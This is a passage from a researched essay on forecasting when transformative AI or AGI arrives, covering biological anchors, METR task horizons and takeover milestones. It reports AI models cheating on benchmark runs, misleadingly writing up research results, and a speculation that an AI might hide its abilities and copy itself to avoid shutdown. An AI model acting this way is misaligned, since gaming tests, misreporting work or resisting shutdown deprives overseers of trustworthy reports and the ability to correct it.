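| Genome | training a network with one adjustable setting per byte of the human genome, on lessons lasting years | 10% |
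| Neural network, medium horizon | training the larger network on lessons lasting hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | training the larger network on lessons lasting months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | all animal brains have done since the first neurons | 10% |
| None of these | more than evolution | 10% |

Most of the anchors depend on an estimate of how fast the brain computes. Cotra used 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the same figure as Terrile. The brain has between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the connections between neurons, and each carries a signal 0.1 to 2 times a second. A person takes about a billion seconds to grow from a baby into an adult at peak productivity, so the brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> operations in that time. Training AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft II*, had already taken a tenth of that.

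Cotra doubted that a lifetime's worth would be enough, because AI models learn much more slowly than people. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, trained on as much text as a person could read in a hundred lifetimes, and AlphaStar practised for 10,000 lifetimes. So she multiplied the lifetime figure by a thousand, and still gave the anchor only a 5% chance of being right.

For the neural network anchors, Cotra assumed a model that does 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second of experience, ten times as many as the brain. Larger models need more lessons, and her estimates imply that one this size would need around 10<sup>15</sup>. If each lesson lasts one second, the total is 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>15</sup>, or 10<sup>31</sup> operations. But a model that has to plan a year ahead may need a year of experience per lesson to find out whether a plan worked. A year is about thirty million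 seconds, so the total rises to around 10<sup>38</sup>. Cotra said her largest source of uncertainty was the length of these lessons.

Cotra estimated the computation done over the course of evolution by multiplying the time since the first neurons by the computing that animals did each second. Animals with neurons have existed for about 600 million years, or roughly 10<sup>16</sup> seconds. For most of that time our ancestors were tiny, so she used nematodes, small worms with a few thousand synapses, as a stand-in. She assumed a population of 10<sup>21</sup> animals doing 10,000 operations a second each, which makes 10<sup>25</sup> operations a second, or 10<sup>41</sup> over the whole period. The worms dominate the total because there are so many of them. Together, the seven billion humans alive in 2020 did slightly less computing per second than the nematodes.

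Cotra offered the evolution figure as a rough ceiling because natural selection is a wasteful way to find a good design. The size of an animal population depends on the food supply, not on how many animals an efficient search would need. An animal with better genes for intelligence may still die in a flood, whereas researchers can test for the ability they want. AlphaStar was also evidence that people search more efficiently than evolution. Its whole training run used less computation than evolution used in one second. If researchers were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as a primitive jellyfish.

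She concluded that evolution's total or less had about a 90% chance of being enough. She could see a case for 75%, but not for 50% or less. In the remaining cases, she assumed that transformative AI would not come this century.

The ceiling is less certain than the arithmetic makes it look. The 10<sup>41</sup> operations cover animals' nervous systems but not their environment. Researchers repeating evolution would need to build or simulate some substitute for the oceans, predators and weather, and Cotra's 90% assumes that they have the data and environments they need. Evolution on Earth may also have been lucky. People can only ask the question on a planet where evolution succeeded, so if most planets with worms never evolve anything more intelligent, a second attempt would probably need more operations than the Earth's total. Someone could accept every figure in Cotra's sum and still reasonably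 give a 75% chance that evolution's total would be enough.

Cotra, like Davidson, based her lower bound on the fact that nobody had yet succeeded. Nobody had built transformative AI with the 10<sup>23</sup> operations that AlphaStar used, so she ruled out anything below that. She also lowered the probability of requirements up to 10<sup>27</sup>, because training AlphaStar had cost only about a million dollars and companies would have spent far more if they had expected a product worth trillions. This leaves a requirement somewhere between 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>41</sup>, a range of 18 orders of magnitude, with a 10% chance that it is higher still.

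### What an error in the requirement costs

An estimate of the requirement that spans eighteen orders of magnitude can still give a useful range of dates if the supply of effective compute grows fast enough. Effective compute is the computation used to train an AI, adjusted for improvements in how efficiently algorithms use it. It grows when companies spend more on training, when chips get cheaper and when researchers find better algorithms.

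Astral Codex Ten compared two rates of growth. Cotra, and Davidson in a later model descended from hers, expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's data and projections, it was actually growing 10.7-fold. Alexander describes the forecast as a matter of crossing about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take GPT-3's 10<sup>23</sup> operations to 10<sup>35</sup>. The rule for years to wait gives:

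| Yearly growth in effective compute | Twelve orders of magnitude | Extra wait if the requirement is a thousand times larger | Cotra's whole range, from floor to ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold | about 22 years | about 5 years | about 32 years |
| 10.7-fold | about 12 years | about 3 years | about 17 years |

If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, underestimating the computing that AGI requires by a factor of a thousand makes the predicted date about three years too early. Faster growth shrinks the error in the date, whether the estimate of the requirement is too low or too high. An exact date can't be calculated without knowing the requirement, but at this rate even a very poor estimate would confine the date to a couple of decades.

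All of this holds only if computing power is what AGI requires. Otherwise the supply of computing power could pass 10<sup>41</sup> without anyone having built AGI.

The growth also has to last. Spending on AI cannot rise several-fold a year for decades, because it would soon exceed the output of the world economy. If growth in effective compute fell from 10.7-fold to 30% a year, a thousandfold error in the requirement would shift the date by 26 years instead of three. A requirement low enough to be reached during the boom would be met on schedule, but one slightly beyond it could take generations, so the late dates are much less certain than the early ones. The figures that 80,000 Hours listed in 2026 showed no sign of a slowdown. They included a finding by Epoch AI that the world's AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, or growing a little over threefold a year, before any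 improvement in algorithms.

### How the forecast has aged

Cotra had expected growth to be slower and to tail off. According to Alexander's summary of her results in *Biological Anchors* (2022), she put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In August 2022 she moved her median from 2050 to 2040, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares her assumptions with those of forecasters in a tournament.

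Alexander reassessed the method four years later and found it sound, but with one input badly wrong. Progress since 2020 had come mostly from more computing power, as Cotra had assumed when many people doubted it, and she had been close on how much companies would be willing to spend and how fast chips would get cheaper. But she had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%.

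Cotra took the estimate mainly from a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, with 44 times less computing. The requirement had halved about every sixteen months, an improvement of nearly 70% a year. Cotra reasonably assumed a slower rate for transformative AI, because it is easier to improve at a narrow task with a clear score. But later work showed that efficiency improves much faster on tasks at the frontier, where researchers have not yet found the easy gains, and matching AlexNet had become an old task. Cotra had acknowledged that she had done very little research on this part of the model.

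The rate of algorithmic progress accounts for most of the error. If we correct only that rate in Cotra's forecast, effective compute grows a little more than eightfold a year, and twelve orders of magnitude take about 13 years instead of 22. Correcting the other growth assumptions as well gives 12 years. Cotra also capped total algorithmic improvement at a hundredfold or a thousandfold for the anchors that require less compute. At threefold a year, algorithms would have passed the hundredfold cap in less than five years and come close to the thousandfold one by 2026.

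The anchors mattered much less. Alexander points out that using only the most plausible one, the neural network with lessons of hours to days, gives nearly the same date as the full mixture, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel. He could not tell whether the method had worked as intended or had been lucky. Years earlier, the pseudonymous critic Nostalgebraist had warned that such an elaborate model can depend on one or two numbers, and had mentioned algorithmic progress as one that deserved suspicion. The AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn had complained that Cotra entered the growth rates as fixed values, although she was unsure of them. Entering them as ranges would have given early dates more probability. The model gave less than a 10% chance to AI arriving as early as forecasters' current median.

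A critic of Alexander on the online forum LessWrong thinks there is a more basic problem. Breaking an unknown quantity into parts, guessing each part and multiplying works only if the person guessing has some idea of every part. When they do, the results are often good. If a calculation has five parts and each guess is wrong by a factor of two, some guesses will be too high and others too low, and the answer will typically be off by a factor of four or five. But if one guess has no connection with the truth, neither does the answer, however carefully the person chose the other four.

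The critic argues that averaging several guesses does not help either, unless the method behind them is reliable. The critic imagines an economist who forecasts growth of 2.5%, with a range of outcomes that runs from the return of Christ to a visit from generous aliens. Hearing that these extremes cancel out would not reassure a government, which would still question how the economist arrived at the middle of the range. The critic considers the evolution anchor as irrelevant to a forecast as the aliens. In the critic's view, the amount of computing individual worms did has no bearing on how humans evolved, and an analyst whose total consists mostly of computing done by nematodes should doubt the whole approach.

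This is a good objection to using 10<sup>41</sup> as an estimate of the requirement, as Cotra did when she gave it a 10% weight in the average. It has less force against using the number as a ceiling. If all animal brains together were enough to produce human intelligence, it does not matter that most of the worms contributed nothing, because leaving them out would only lower the ceiling. A ceiling fails when the sum omits something necessary, such as the environment or luck. Alexander found that the middle anchor alone gives much the same date, which also weakens the comparison with the economist but is not an independent reason to trust the middle anchor.

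### A requirement that falls

Yudkowsky had attacked the anchors in 2021 for a different reason. He argued that AGI requires less computing as people learn more, and that biology shows only how much evolution used with its own methods. He therefore thought an estimate based on copying evolution was bound to be too high, by an amount nobody could work out in advance, and that it made no sense to treat the true figure as equally likely to be higher or lower.

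Yudkowsky argued that comparing resources proves nothing. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer, because brains and chips obviously use energy in completely different ways. He held that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing computation seems more reasonable only because people understand less about it.

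He also doubted that better algorithms steadily reduce the computing needed for a given result. Cotra's model had that amount halving every two or three years, which seemed to him to imply that a team with the methods of 2006 could have played professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times as much computing as AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best players in 2016. In 2006 researchers were only just learning how to train networks with more than a few layers, and he did not believe that a modest amount of extra computing would have made up for that.

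Yudkowsky has turned out to be partly right. Cotra's forecast went wrong in its estimate of how fast the requirement falls as knowledge grows, which he had said was hard to graph. The error made her dates too late, as he had expected. But he had also expected researchers to find a very different approach before the current one succeeded, and Alexander thinks this has not happened. The one recent change Alexander finds interesting is that since about 2024 developers have let models do more computing while they work on an answer. He thinks this is too small to count as a new approach, but the LessWrong critic says it is exactly the kind of thing Yudkowsky had in mind.

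If knowledge only lowers the requirement, biology can help set an upper bound on it but not a lower one. The evolution anchor supports the claim that a certain amount of computing would probably be enough, but no fact about brains or worms shows that less would be insufficient. For a lower bound, Cotra had to rely on what had already failed, which shows only what was insufficient with the methods of the time. An argument from biology can therefore make a very late date for AGI less likely, but it cannot rule out an early one.

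Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of Yudkowsky's criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made about how transformative AI would be developed. In a separate essay, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed that nobody would build transformative AI by the brute trial and error whose computing needs Cotra estimated, and that computing power was probably not the only obstacle. Unlike a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on the temperature, Cotra's model leaves out influences that are almost certain to matter, so Karnofsky did not treat its results as showing the most likely year.

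He used it to decide which probabilities were hard to defend. By 2060, on Cotra's figures, companies would be able to afford some of the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing, and researchers would have had forty years to solve the other problems. He would therefore be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then. He gave it a 50% chance, and had trouble understanding anyone who went below 25% or above 75%. By 2100, when it might be affordable to repeat the computation done by evolution, he put the chance at two in three and considered anything from one in three to 90% defensible. For 2036, his range was 10% to 50%.

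These limits apply to what Karnofsky thought a reasonable person could believe, not to the dates themselves. His essay allows a one in three chance that transformative AI will not arrive by 2100. Still, the limits rule out some confident opinions, such as the view that AI this century is too speculative to plan for. They have also held up better than Cotra's median. Someone who now expects transformative AI around 2030 disagrees with her median by two decades, but disagrees with Karnofsky only about whether his 50% maximum for 2036 was too low.

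Readers at the time may not have treated the forecast so loosely. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky said he believed that as late as 2020 Open Philanthropy's view of the dates had centred on Cotra's median, and that bad estimates like this had determined how it spent its money. A funder who expected the date to be 2050 would sensibly have supported slow, long-term research, and would have fewer results by now.

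### The earliest plausible date

The futurist Alexey Turchin objected to using medians at all. If safety researchers aim to be ready by the median date for dangerous AI, and the median is correct, they will be too late in half of all cases. Similarly, an engineer responsible for a bridge needs to know the earliest time it might collapse more than the average. In *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*, Turchin (2021) therefore tried to estimate the earliest plausible date.

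Turchin first published the argument in 2019 under a milder title. The journal's reviewers had advised him to remove specific dates, in case they encouraged governments to race for the technology. He restored them two years later because governments were already racing. His argument covered any AI able to cause a global catastrophe, not only AGI. Such an AI might act alone and win most conflicts with humans, help people design weapons such as new viruses, or run a state that already has nuclear weapons and mass surveillance. Only some of these would be a takeover in the Skynet sense, so Turchin's dangerous AI could arrive well before Skynet.

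He put the earliest plausible date before 2030 and offered five lines of evidence that he considered partly independent:

- AI researchers would have access to as much computing power as a human brain during the 2020s.
- The size and performance of neural networks, if they kept improving at the same rate, would reach roughly human level around 2025.
- Surveys of experts gave AGI about a 10% chance of arriving within the decade.
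- Several models of world history in which growth keeps accelerating reach infinity between about 2025 and 2030.
- The number of people interested in AI doubles every five to ten years, so a randomly chosen one probably lives near the end of the period before AGI, perhaps a decade away from it.

The first two arguments rely on the same growth in computing that Cotra used, and have the same weakness if computing is not what is missing. The survey adds expert opinion, which Evans would call an average of guesses. A growth curve that reaches infinity must at some point stop fitting the data, and it has no particular connection with AI. The last argument puts AGI about ten years away whenever someone makes it. A person who used it in 2001, when interest in AI was also growing, would have expected AGI around 2011. Five arguments that agree on 2030 therefore provide much less support than five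 independent measurements would.

Turchin defined "earliest" inconsistently. In his summary it is the date by which the chance reaches 10%, but later in the paper he sets the threshold at 5%. In the survey he relied on, the chance of AGI rose by about 1.25 percentage points a year, so the two thresholds give dates four years apart. The choice between them depends on how much risk a person will tolerate before acting, not on any fact about AI. Turchin thought 5% was already too much to ignore, and compared it with nuclear war, whose chance he put at around 1% a year.

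Whatever threshold we choose, the result is not a strict lower bound. If dangerous AI has at least a 10% chance of arriving before 2030, it could still arrive on any date, but we can't safely assume that it is further off than 2030. Turchin stressed that his date was not a prediction, and by his own figures 2030 will most likely pass without a catastrophe. Yet he reported in 2021 that some early predictions for 2021 and 2022 had become "clearly not true", and took this, along with newer data, as a reason to revise his estimate. Uneventful years cannot refute a 10% chance, but they should gradually lower it, for the same reason that seventy years without AGI lowered Davidson's estimate.

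## The view that measured trends can replace a specification

In 2025 METR, a research nonprofit, published a chart close to the one Evans had said nobody could draw. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* rated AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take people. The rating had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

Extrapolating from such a chart requires no theory of intelligence. A parent who knows nothing about the biology of growth can use pencil marks on a door frame to predict roughly when a child will reach a shelf, as long as they know the shelf's height. People who favour this approach think AI ability is now measured well enough to make similar predictions. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according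 to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The procedure, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes in detail, has four steps:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.
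2. An AI model attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. Reviewers then look for runs in which the model cheated.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which gives the model's chance of success on a task of any length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. The length at which it crosses 80% is the 80% time horizon.

The curve has the form

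chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)<sup>b</sup>)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50% horizon of about 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. Those two figures make b about 0.8. If the curve held far beyond the tasks METR has timed, the model would have a 14% chance of completing a task that takes a person a month.

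A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task a model can manage, though people often take it to mean that the model can work alone for two hours. Models usually finish faster than people do. Success also varies between tasks of the same length, so the model does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The comparison is with people who are new to the work, such as freelance contractors, and an employee who already knew the project might need much less time.

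### The latest measurements

GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of about three and a half minutes in 2023. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4.9 hours in November 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 17.4 hours five months later. The measured pace depends on the start date. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision with 228 tasks, the doubling time was 196 days from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Metavert's more recent fit gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023 (95% confidence interval 104 to 158).

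The time horizons of the newest models are hard to measure. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR warns that horizons above that length are unreliable. METR had human times for only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. The confidence interval for Mythos Preview's horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was hard to measure because it cheated on some runs. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if METR left them out, and more than 270 hours if METR counted them as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement.

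In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. A large systematic error could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. At 129 days per doubling, a 2.3-fold error in the present horizon shifts a forecast by only five months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which could also distort the doubling time.

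### From a trend to a date

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project use the trend to forecast the "automated coder". This is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. An automated coder need not be an AGI, but they expect it to speed up the research that leads to one.

In the original model, a forecaster chooses the time horizon that an automated coder would need and estimates how much effective compute an AI system must have to reach it. The forecast date is when AI companies are likely to have that much compute. This method again compares supply with a requirement, in this case a task length.

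In the December 2025 version, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was late 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was early 2032. By April they had moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, explained that new models had kept to the fast recent trend. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. METR's data supported the change in doubling time, but the new horizon requirement was a judgment.

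Lifland put the required horizon at 125 years. He thought an automated coder would have to be more reliable than Kokotajlo assumed, and that its tasks would be longer, partly because they had different ways of counting work that many people do in parallel. In a reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog, he tried his own numbers in Kokotajlo's version of the model. His slower doubling time moved the date from June to October 2028. Raising the requirement from one year to 125 then moved it to December 2029.

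That second change is surprisingly small. A 125-fold increase is about seven doublings, which would take 31 months at 4.5 months each. In the model it takes 14 months, because the forecasters expect the horizon's doubling time to shorten. Their disagreement about the requirement therefore affects the forecast much less than it would if the doubling time stayed constant.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in August that it was unclear what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their engineers. For the second, suppose that AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast and that an automated coder would make them nine times as fast. The extra speed has to grow from 0.5 to 8, which is four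 doublings, and the forecaster estimates how long each will take. This measure is closer to the milestone, but someone still has to choose the ninefold speedup as the requirement.

The August forecasts were only slightly earlier than those of April. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. This milestone is more demanding than the automated coder, and in August even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group changed their minds mainly because of new evidence from METR about the speed of progress at Anthropic.

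### Two finish lines on one trend

A simpler calculation shows how much depends on the finish line. Start with the 17.4 hours of Mythos Preview in mid-April 2026 and assume a constant doubling time. Let one finish line be a task that takes a person a month of work, about 167 hours, and the other a task that takes ten years, about 20,000 hours. The rule for years to wait, restated in doublings, is

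days to wait = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(required horizon ÷ present horizon)

The one-month task is 3.3 doublings away and the ten-year task 10.2. METR's three main estimates of the doubling time give these dates for a 50% chance of success:

| Doubling time | One-month task | Ten-year task | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | January 2027 | October 2028 | 20 months |
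| 129 days (trend since 2023) | June 2027 | November 2029 | 29 months |
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | January 2028 | September 2031 | 44 months |

At the middle rate, choosing the ten-year task instead of the one-month task moves the date by 29 months. Across METR's confidence interval for the doubling time, 104 to 158 days, the one-month date moves by six months and the ten-year date by eighteen. If we doubt which period to extrapolate from and allow any doubling time from 89 to 196 days, the ten-year date moves by three years, which is more than the 29 months from the choice of task.

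Requiring success 80% of the time instead of 50% also delays both middle dates by about ten months, because the projection then starts from 3.1 hours.

As with effective compute, fast growth keeps the ranges narrow. Raising the threshold from ten-year tasks to tasks a thousand times longer would delay the projected date by only three and a half years at the middle growth rate. But the calculation works only if the trend continues far beyond the longest tasks anyone has timed.

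### Defining the line by removing the humans

Cotra has proposed endpoints that do not depend on task length. In a 2026 post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she warned that changing the definition of powerful AI can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects it within a few years. She suggested asking what would happen to a sector of the economy if all the people in it, or all the machines, disappeared.

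A sector reaches what Cotra calls *adequacy* when it can keep producing something, even very slowly, without people. Agriculture has not, because it would stop without them, however many tractors remained. A sector reaches *parity* when losing its AI systems would slow it more than losing its people would, and *supremacy* when removing the people would increase output. Chess has reached supremacy, because a human partner now only hinders a chess computer.

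Cotra applied these definitions to AI research and to AI production, which includes the chip factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI systems. For AI research, she expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year, which puts supremacy around 2031. AI production would reach the same milestones later, as companies built enough robots and other machinery. She thought AI systems could learn the necessary physical skills quickly once they had reached supremacy in research.

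These milestones are better evidence of AI's independence than a task horizon is, but they are hard to observe. No company will remove its whole research staff to see whether the work continues. Cotra would not have been totally shocked to learn that AI research had already reached adequacy. A reader had similarly objected that no company will ever face the choice that defines the automated coder. One of the forecasters agreed but said the alternatives they had considered all seemed worse.

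### Faster progress and a failed invention

Two pieces of evidence from late 2026 are relevant to these milestones, one about how much AI helps researchers and the other about how well it performs without them.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures from METR staff who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Other analyses of the index gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps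 80% of the current acceleration.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. Using the public graph, dprkay suggested in a LessWrong post, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), that there was a one-off jump when the larger Mythos models appeared, followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before. The jump would not repeat every year, so a forecaster who treated the whole gain as a faster trend would get dates that were too early.

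Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much researchers' effective labour would have to rise to double the overall pace of AI progress. If computing power for training grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so effective labour must rise by a factor of four to nine. Because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, Cotra settled on a factor of about ten, though she called it very uncertain. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a factor of about twelve.

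If better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, assuming a constant doubling time will give dates that are too late. Cotra concluded that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the following year.

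In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could do AI research without human researchers. They asked two models to invent a method for the later stages of AI training that would match one human researchers had devised. The human method, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, came from a recent paper the two models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after a correction for how much its method slowed training, and seemed to have copied older techniques. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and wrote up their results misleadingly.

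Newer models that had probably seen the paper during training still did not fully match it, so a lack of ideas was not the only problem. Owen and Bye concluded that AI was far from automating AI research, but noted that recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have.

The two findings are compatible because one concerns removing AI and the other concerns removing people. On METR's central guesses, Anthropic's progress without the recent help from AI would fall from 2 to about 1.2 times its earlier rate, a loss of 40%. Parity would require losing all the human researchers to slow progress less than losing all the AI. In Epoch AI's test, models without people fell 85% short of what people had achieved. That test covered one training method, which is too little to settle how far away parity is, but it is a reason not to read a doubling of speed as a sign that researchers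 are nearly dispensable. A forecaster can extrapolate the acceleration for as long as people remain to fill the gaps. Forecasting beyond that point requires an estimate of when models will fill the gaps themselves, which can't be extrapolated from a single test.

### Whether the curve keeps its shape

A critic can object that METR assumes steady exponential growth, which appears as a straight line on its chart. METR replies that this fits the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than linear growth or a curve that shoots up to infinity, and that it has seen no slowdown that would justify a curve that levels off. This is a good defence of the line as a description of the past, but small departures from it would make a large difference over ten doublings.

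Suppose the first doubling takes 129 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches ten-year tasks in August 2028, instead of November 2029 with a constant doubling time. The waiting times (129 + 116 + 104 and so on) never add up to more than 1,290 days, so the horizon would pass every finite length by October 2029. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the one before, the horizon reaches ten-year tasks in January 2032. Under the same two assumptions, the date for one-month tasks varies only between April and July 2027. We can therefore use the trend to date nearby milestones much more reliably than distant ones.

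People who know the data well disagree about whether the trend will speed up or slow down. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect it to speed up. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, took up a sizable share of developers' computing. Cotra's forecast fell in between. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she says she started from the long-run trend, which implied a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours at the end of 2026, and raised her median to 24 hours in case the faster recent pace continued. METR's estimate for a model released in February 2026 was already about 12 hours.

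The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that tasks lasting from two to thirty minutes were almost equally hard for them. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, which may account for part of the faster trend. It cannot account for all of it, because the horizon also doubled about every hundred days after that, from Sonnet's one hour to Mythos Preview's 17.4 hours.

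### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR chooses self-contained tasks with clear instructions and results that a program can score. Most jobs involve other people, unstated knowledge and results that are harder to judge. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. Some of its November tasks called for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

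Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with what OpenAI and Google had reported about work inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

Someone who trusts the trend can answer that a constant gap only delays the date. A factor of 33 to 41 is a little over five doublings, or 21 to 23 months at 129 days each. METR supports this reply with its finding of similar exponential trends in other fields, though they start from very different levels. But Naam found that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October. If it keeps widening, the trend for real work is slower, and forecasters should extrapolate from that trend instead. Part of the gap may also come from Naam's method, which infers METR horizons from other benchmarks because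 METR had no reliable measurements for the newest models.

### A scale without a mark for takeover

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that any current measure shows how much more capable one model is than another. Unlike a degree Celsius, a benchmark point doesn't always represent the same amount, so a one-point gain might reflect a trivial improvement or an enormous one, and scores can do little more than rank models. If Lewis is right, task length could follow a smooth curve whether or not the capabilities that matter jump suddenly.

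Forecasters can partly avoid this by predicting a score without interpreting it. People could check the prediction that "a model will complete half of METR's one-month tasks by June 2027", provided METR builds enough one-month tasks. Turning it into a forecast of AGI requires the further assumption that such a model would be an AGI, which METR's data cannot show.

A takeover is even further removed from what the trends measure. The ability an AI would need depends partly on how well its opponents guard their computers and weapons and how quickly they notice an attack. The same model might succeed against a careless government and fail against a prepared one, so no fixed point on either axis can mark the danger. A longer time horizon also does not show whether a model would try to take control.

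Cotra names a point by which takeover would be possible, which is when AI production reaches supremacy. She places this well past the first self-sufficient AI. Every country would then depend on a fully automated military, and she thinks AI systems could trivially take over if they wanted to. But this is only a sufficient condition, so takeover might become possible much earlier. Production supremacy also requires mines, factories and robots, and METR's chart of programming tasks does not measure progress in any of them.

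## The view that a deliberate achievement would be recognised

Someone who cannot forecast when AGI will arrive may still be able to recognise it when it does. A prospector does not know how long it will take to find gold, but has the tools to test whether a yellow stone is gold. On this view, people who build AGI deliberately will probably know when they have built it.

The leading AI companies already do much of what recognition would require. They test their models constantly, so a jump in ability would show up in results that their own staff read. They would gain from announcing success, because it would attract investors, customers and researchers. They cannot easily hide the attempt either. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion of computing commitments in its filing to go public. A company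 that spends on this scale has suppliers, shareholders and rivals who want to know what the money is buying.

Spending shows that a company is trying to build something, but not whether it has succeeded. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were helping to make.

An unplanned AGI would be harder to notice, because nobody would be looking for it. Terrile assumed that self-awareness emerges in any sufficiently complex thinking system, whether or not its designers want it. He said a machine that came to care about its own survival might hide its abilities until people could no longer shut it down, perhaps because it had made spare copies of itself or prepared to strike first. He thought people might already have crossed this threshold without knowing.

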